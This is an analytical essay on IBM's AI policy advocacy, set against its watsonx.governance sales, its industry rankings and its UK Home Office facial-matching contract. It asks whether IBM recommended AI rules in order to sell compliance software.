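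Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (October 2025) asked Krishna about his priorities. He said that IBM had advocated federal legislation and that he was "actually sorry" about the defeat of Senator Ted Cruz's proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The preemption Montgomery had requested in 2023 would have replaced state duties with federal ones, whereas a moratorium can block state laws without putting anything in their place.

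Axios then asked which rules the federal government should impose. Krishna cited existing laws against mail fraud and consumer abuse, and said they could stop "complete misuse". He did not mention impact assessments or bias tests. The interview was short and edited, so the omission may mean little, but it fits the direction of the February filing.

### Krishna's position in 2026

Krishna made a larger concession in May 2026, when the US government was examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. In a Fox Business interview (*IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*), he said such reviews would serve everybody well if officials reached their judgment within "a few days or a few weeks", but he feared a "bloated bureaucracy" if they took longer. He also repeated that banking and healthcare regulators should govern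 uses of AI.

These reviews examine the model itself, before anyone knows all its uses, and IBM had spent six years advising governments not to regulate models themselves. Krishna did not say whether officials could block a release or only advise on it. If they can only advise, his acceptance of the reviews is consistent with his opposition to licences. If they can block a release, a review amounts to a licence with a short waiting time, and his objection to licences would be only to their cost and delay.

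IBM has been more consistent in opposing a pause in AI development. Montgomery told the Senate in 2023 that a six-month pause was unnecessary because "these systems are within our control today". That August, Krishna argued for regulating harmful uses instead of pausing the technology, according to Lokmat Times' *Regulate bad AI use cases, not whole tech* (2023). Sandip Patel, the head of IBM in India and South Asia, made the same argument in Business Standard's *Vigilance, not pause, answer to AI risks* (2026).

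Krishna has become more critical of European regulation. In May 2023 he claimed credit for IBM's help in drafting the European Union's AI rules. In November 2026 he said in IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026) that over-regulation in Europe had left "no ecosystem at all", and he praised India for its restraint. He was exaggerating, since Europe has AI companies such as Mistral in France. Meanwhile, IBM advertises that watsonx.governance covers the EU AI Act, among other rules, and promises to reduce the cost of complying.

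A company can honestly sell help with a law it dislikes. Krishna's criticism of the EU's law counts against the view that IBM promotes regulation to sell software, because that law is probably one of the product's better selling points. IBM may also rely on that selling point less than it used to. In November 2023 it put upcoming regulations first in its list of reasons to buy watsonx.governance. Its current product page opens with "measurable business value" and faster growth, and covers compliance further down. In IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026), Patel praised India's light rules and also called AI governance "very, very critical", which suggests that companies need governance even where no law requires it.

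IBM has said little about US bills that might put its advice into law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) highlighted its provisions on transparency, audits and preemption, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it would override some state laws. Two days before the draft's release, Krishna (2026) praised President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, but he discussed only security and open-source software.

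IBM does not seem to have taken a public position on the Obernolte–Trahan draft or the other frontier AI bills of 2026. Its earlier requests suggest that it would welcome the preemption and accept the transparency rules. It would probably resist mandatory outside audits, even though they would give the audited companies a new reason to buy watsonx.governance.

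## Sales, conduct and outside judgements

IBM does not publish its revenue from watsonx.governance, so outsiders cannot work out how much a law requiring audits or impact assessments would be worth to the company. It publishes figures for larger groups of products, some of which are easy to mistake for a measure of the governance business.

### What the sales figures include

In late 2023 Krishna said that watsonx had won bookings in the low hundreds of millions of dollars in the third quarter and could well reach a billion dollars a year, according to Storyboard18's *Having safeguards is better than having no guardrails* (2023). Bookings are orders, which may take years to become revenue. The third quarter ended in September and watsonx.governance went on sale in December, so little or none of the bookings total can have come from it.

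The figure may also have covered more than watsonx. In January 2026 IBM told investors that its whole generative AI "book of business" was in the low hundreds of millions in the same quarter. According to IBM's *2025 Annual Report*, the book of business is a running total of software sales, the yearly value of new software subscriptions, and signed consulting contracts. It gives a rough idea of demand but isn't revenue.

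By the end of 2025 the total had passed $12.5 billion, with more than $10.5 billion from consulting and more than $2 billion from software. IBM's software revenue for 2024 and 2025 together was about $57 billion, so generative AI products were a small part of its software business, and governance was one of several such products. Some governance sales may fall outside the $2 billion, because watsonx.governance also supervises older predictive models, and IBM may not count those sales as generative AI.

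The audited accounts are no more specific. In IBM's *REVENUE RECOGNITION* note, the smallest category that includes governance is Data, which brought in $6.3 billion in 2025, up from $5.6 billion in 2024. Data also includes databases, data security, data integration and AI assistants. The annual report lists "AI tools and governance" as one item in this category and gives no separate figure for it.

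The latest results have the same limitation. IBM (2026) reported that Data revenue grew 19% in the third quarter of 2026, within total software revenue of $7.8 billion. Some of that growth may have come from acquired businesses, since IBM had spent $11.4 billion on acquisitions since January and had expected to complete its purchase of Confluent, a data-streaming company, by mid-year. IBM also stopped reporting its generative AI total after the January figures, saying that AI was now part of everything it sold. That may be true, but the total was the only regular figure for IBM's AI sales.

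IBM's executives sometimes mention governance to investors. In April 2026 Krishna said that IBM was helping clients "orchestrate, deploy and govern AI", but his statement on the October results did not mention governance.

IBM says its own productivity programme was saving it $4.5 billion a year by the end of 2025. The company calculated that figure itself, for its whole operation, and did not attribute any of it to governance software, so a customer can't use it to estimate what watsonx.governance would save.

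### What the analysts ranked

Two market research firms have placed IBM among the leading suppliers. Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy (2025) assessed AI governance platforms for one of them, IDC, in *IDC MarketScape* in December 2025. According to IBM, IDC gave each supplier one score for its present capabilities and another for how well its strategy matched what customers would need over the next three to five years. The capabilities score covers the product and how the company sells and runs its business. IDC named both IBM and Microsoft as Leaders.

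Gartner's ranking of June 2026 also used two scales, which Gartner's *FAQ* calls "Ability to Execute" and "Completeness of Vision". IBM ranked highest on both, according to a description of the chart by OneTrust, a competitor. Truyo and ServiceNow were also Leaders.

Gartner's companion report, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), compared products from 13 suppliers on 13 capabilities, such as audit trails, evidence collection and ease of implementation. It also considered four uses of the software, and IBM did not lead in all of them. Holistic AI, another competitor, advertises that it ranked first for AI risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5. That use is the closest to the duties IBM recommended to Congress, so a buyer concerned with those duties might learn more from this score than from IBM's place on the main chart.

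These rankings can help a bank choose a supplier, but they do not measure whether the bank's customers are better off after it installs the software. Gartner's 13 capabilities do not include the accuracy of bias alerts, and neither firm's method compares wrongful loan refusals at companies that use such a product with those at companies that don't. In the notice that Ashoori and Byrd reproduced under IBM's announcement, Gartner describes its findings as opinions and says that it does not advise buyers to choose only the highest-rated suppliers.

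IDC and Gartner also seem to define the market differently, since IDC names Microsoft a Leader but Gartner does not include it among its 13 suppliers. The market has become more crowded since July 2023, when the Futurum Group wrote that watsonx.governance had no competing products.

### The facial recognition contract

IBM sells its governance software partly on its reputation for responsible conduct, which comes partly from a promise Krishna made two months after he became chief executive. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, he wrote to Congress that IBM would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that the letter also opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

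IBM was more specific that September, when it warned about one-to-many matching, in which a system compares one person's face with a database of many. It called this the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. It also asked the US government for export controls, because foreign governments might use facial recognition to suppress dissent.

On 28 June 2023, seven weeks after announcing watsonx, IBM signed a contract with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, for a national system to match fingerprints and faces. The Home Office's award notice (2023) sets out five stages. In the first two, IBM would take over a fingerprint platform built by Fujitsu and add more kinds of fingerprint search for the police. The third would move immigration records to the platform and install a face-matching algorithm. The fourth would add passport and other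 records, and the fifth would provide facial matching for law enforcement. The contract runs for five years, and the Home Office can extend it by three.

The notice gave the value as £65.7 million, but Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* gives the correct figure as £54.7 million. The plan included facial matching for the police from the start.

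Campaigners accused IBM of breaking its promise. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law, and that IBM must therefore stop selling it. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK said that IBM was willing to "step over the body and memory of George Floyd" for a government contract.

IBM denied any conflict. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, said the company no longer offered general purpose facial recognition and the British platform would help police and immigration services identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs. He added that the platform could not accept video, which a system would typically need to pick out faces in a crowd. In a second statement, which WRAL TechWire reprinted, IBM said the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment".

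IBM's defence depends heavily on what "general purpose" means, and Biometric Update found that IBM's policy paper used the phrase without defining it. If it means a standard product that any customer can buy, a system built for one ministry does not break the promise. Mufti's point about video also matters, because comparing a suspect's photograph with a database is different from scanning everyone in a street.

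But IBM's September 2020 warning was about one-to-many matching, which the British platform does. The risk of a false match doesn't depend on video. Wilding noted that police use of facial recognition had been linked to wrongful arrests in the United States. The contract may fit the wording of Krishna's letter, but it is hard to reconcile with the reasons IBM gave three months later for its position.

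In the same month of 2020, Amazon and Microsoft made narrower promises that were easier to check. Amazon suspended police use of its face comparison software in criminal investigations, first for a year and then indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress passed a law on its use. Both companies told Wilding in 2023 that their restrictions still applied.

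IBM could have defended the contract under its own policy of precision regulation, which allows high-risk uses of AI that companies have assessed, documented and tested. In the replies that Wilding and WRAL TechWire quoted, IBM gave no error rates for different racial groups and mentioned no assessment of the system. It may have done this work without publishing it. Still, IBM sells documentation and bias testing, and this was an obvious opportunity to show how it applies them to its own riskiest projects.

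### A favourable case study

The World Economic Forum took a kinder view of IBM in a 2021 case study written with Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The study described IBM's ethics board, staff training, work with universities and free tools such as AI Fairness 360. Ganapini (2021), who summarised the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Responsible Use of Technology*, wrote that IBM had "taken the lead" among private companies and cited its willingness to rethink facial recognition as a sign that it took its values seriously.

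She published her summary about twenty months before the Home Office contract, so neither it nor the case study could cover that deal. She also disclosed that she was working with an IBM research team under Francesca Rossi, then co-chair of the company's ethics board. The case study is useful evidence that IBM had set up procedures for ethical review, but it can't show whether they would stop a profitable contract. The public record doesn't show whether the board reviewed the Home Office contract.

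Ganapini did not think such procedures were enough. She wrote that companies can be fully trustworthy only where independent bodies oversee them, the law is clear and the public is well informed.

### Did IBM ask for rules in order to sell software?

The argument that IBM's policy advice served its sales has four premises:

1. IBM sells software that helps companies carry out the duties it recommended.
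2. Making those duties compulsory would increase IBM's sales.
3. IBM's leaders expected the increase to be large enough to matter.
4. That expectation changed what they asked for.

The match between the duties and the software is well documented. Compulsory duties would probably also raise sales, since IBM already tells customers that regulation is a reason to buy. In June 2026 Ashoori and Byrd listed the pressure to comply with new regulations among the reasons companies need governance. But IBM would have to share the extra business with at least twelve competitors, and the law would have to be clear. The Futurum Group wondered in 2023 whether watsonx.governance could turn vague regulations into adequate company policies, and whether customers would set up competent ethics committees to use it.

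There is much less evidence about how much money IBM's leaders expected. The Data category accounts for about 9% of IBM's revenue, and governance is an unknown fraction of that. Consulting may have more to gain than software. In January 2026 IBM's finance chief, James Kavanaugh, said that clients needed help "designing, deploying, and governing AI at scale", and consultants already bring in most of IBM's generative AI business. A new law could be lucrative for the consulting business even if watsonx.governance remained a minor product.

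The claim that sales changed IBM's advice is the hardest to support. IBM opposed licences and compulsory outside audits, both of which would have given companies more to document. In a CNBC interview that Storyboard18 reported in December 2023, Krishna said that Congress should pass legislation "that requires us to be legally liable for what our models do". Such a law would have exposed IBM to lawsuits. His position went further than that of Montgomery, who had told the Senate that existing law was mostly sufficient.

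A critic could reply that companies afraid of lawsuits buy more governance software, and that may be true. But if supporting a rule and opposing one both count as proof of IBM's self-interest, the argument can't be tested against IBM's policy positions.

In the same interview, Krishna was open about a different commercial interest, protecting IBM's trade secrets. He was willing to share safety tests with the US government, but he worried that officials might put them in a public database and expose IBM's methods. He favored lobbying to prevent this, saying he hoped "that we can influence" the agencies writing the rules to keep such material confidential. That confidentiality would also make it harder for independent researchers to check what companies write about their models.

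A company can sincerely recommend what it sells. A smoke alarm manufacturer may support a law requiring them because it believes they save lives, and it may be right. IBM's researchers were arguing for FactSheets long before watsonx existed. Even if IBM were proven to have a profit motive, that would not make documentation or bias testing a bad idea.

Even if IBM sincerely believes in the rules it recommends, it may give too little thought to alternatives such as compulsory independent audits and a right for individuals to sue over a missing assessment. IBM opposed both, and most of the duties it favoured are ones that companies carry out on themselves. Lawmakers could accept all of IBM's recommendations and still consider measures it left out.

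### Judgements of IBM and studies of the industry

The campaigners who opposed the British contract criticised IBM directly, but over a product it sold. Their published remarks do not mention its advice on AI law or its governance software. The Futurum Group connected regulation with watsonx.governance and treated the connection as a strength of the product. Competitors such as OneTrust and Holistic AI have little reason to complain about the connection, since a law that created customers for IBM would also create customers for them.

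Research on the wider industry is more critical, but it is not evidence about IBM in particular. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 ways companies and governments can bend regulation towards private interests. They looked for these in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits, and found 249 instances. The most common argument in favour of industry was that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%).

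The paper never mentions IBM. Its examples of "Big AI" include Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers say they did not measure whether any of these tactics changed a law. Their categories required a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers of each article had chosen identical labels for only 21 of the 100. The other 25 articles came from a collection the researchers had gathered because of its subject, so the totals do not show how common such behaviour is.

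The list also doesn't fit the suspicion about IBM well. Most of the tactics that Birhane and colleagues describe help companies avoid or weaken regulation, and none involves asking for a rule in order to sell the means of complying with it. The closest is "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics without taking meaningful action, or while undermining the principles it professes. IBM has built real tools, so the first description does not fit. Critics of the Home Office contract might say that the second does, but that charge would concern facial recognition, not IBM's advice on AI law. The study's categories match IBM's later lobbying better. IBM's 2025 warning about conflicting state laws resembles the complaint about inconsistent rules that the researchers found in 7% of the articles, and Krishna's fear of a "bloated bureaucracy" is a complaint about red tape.
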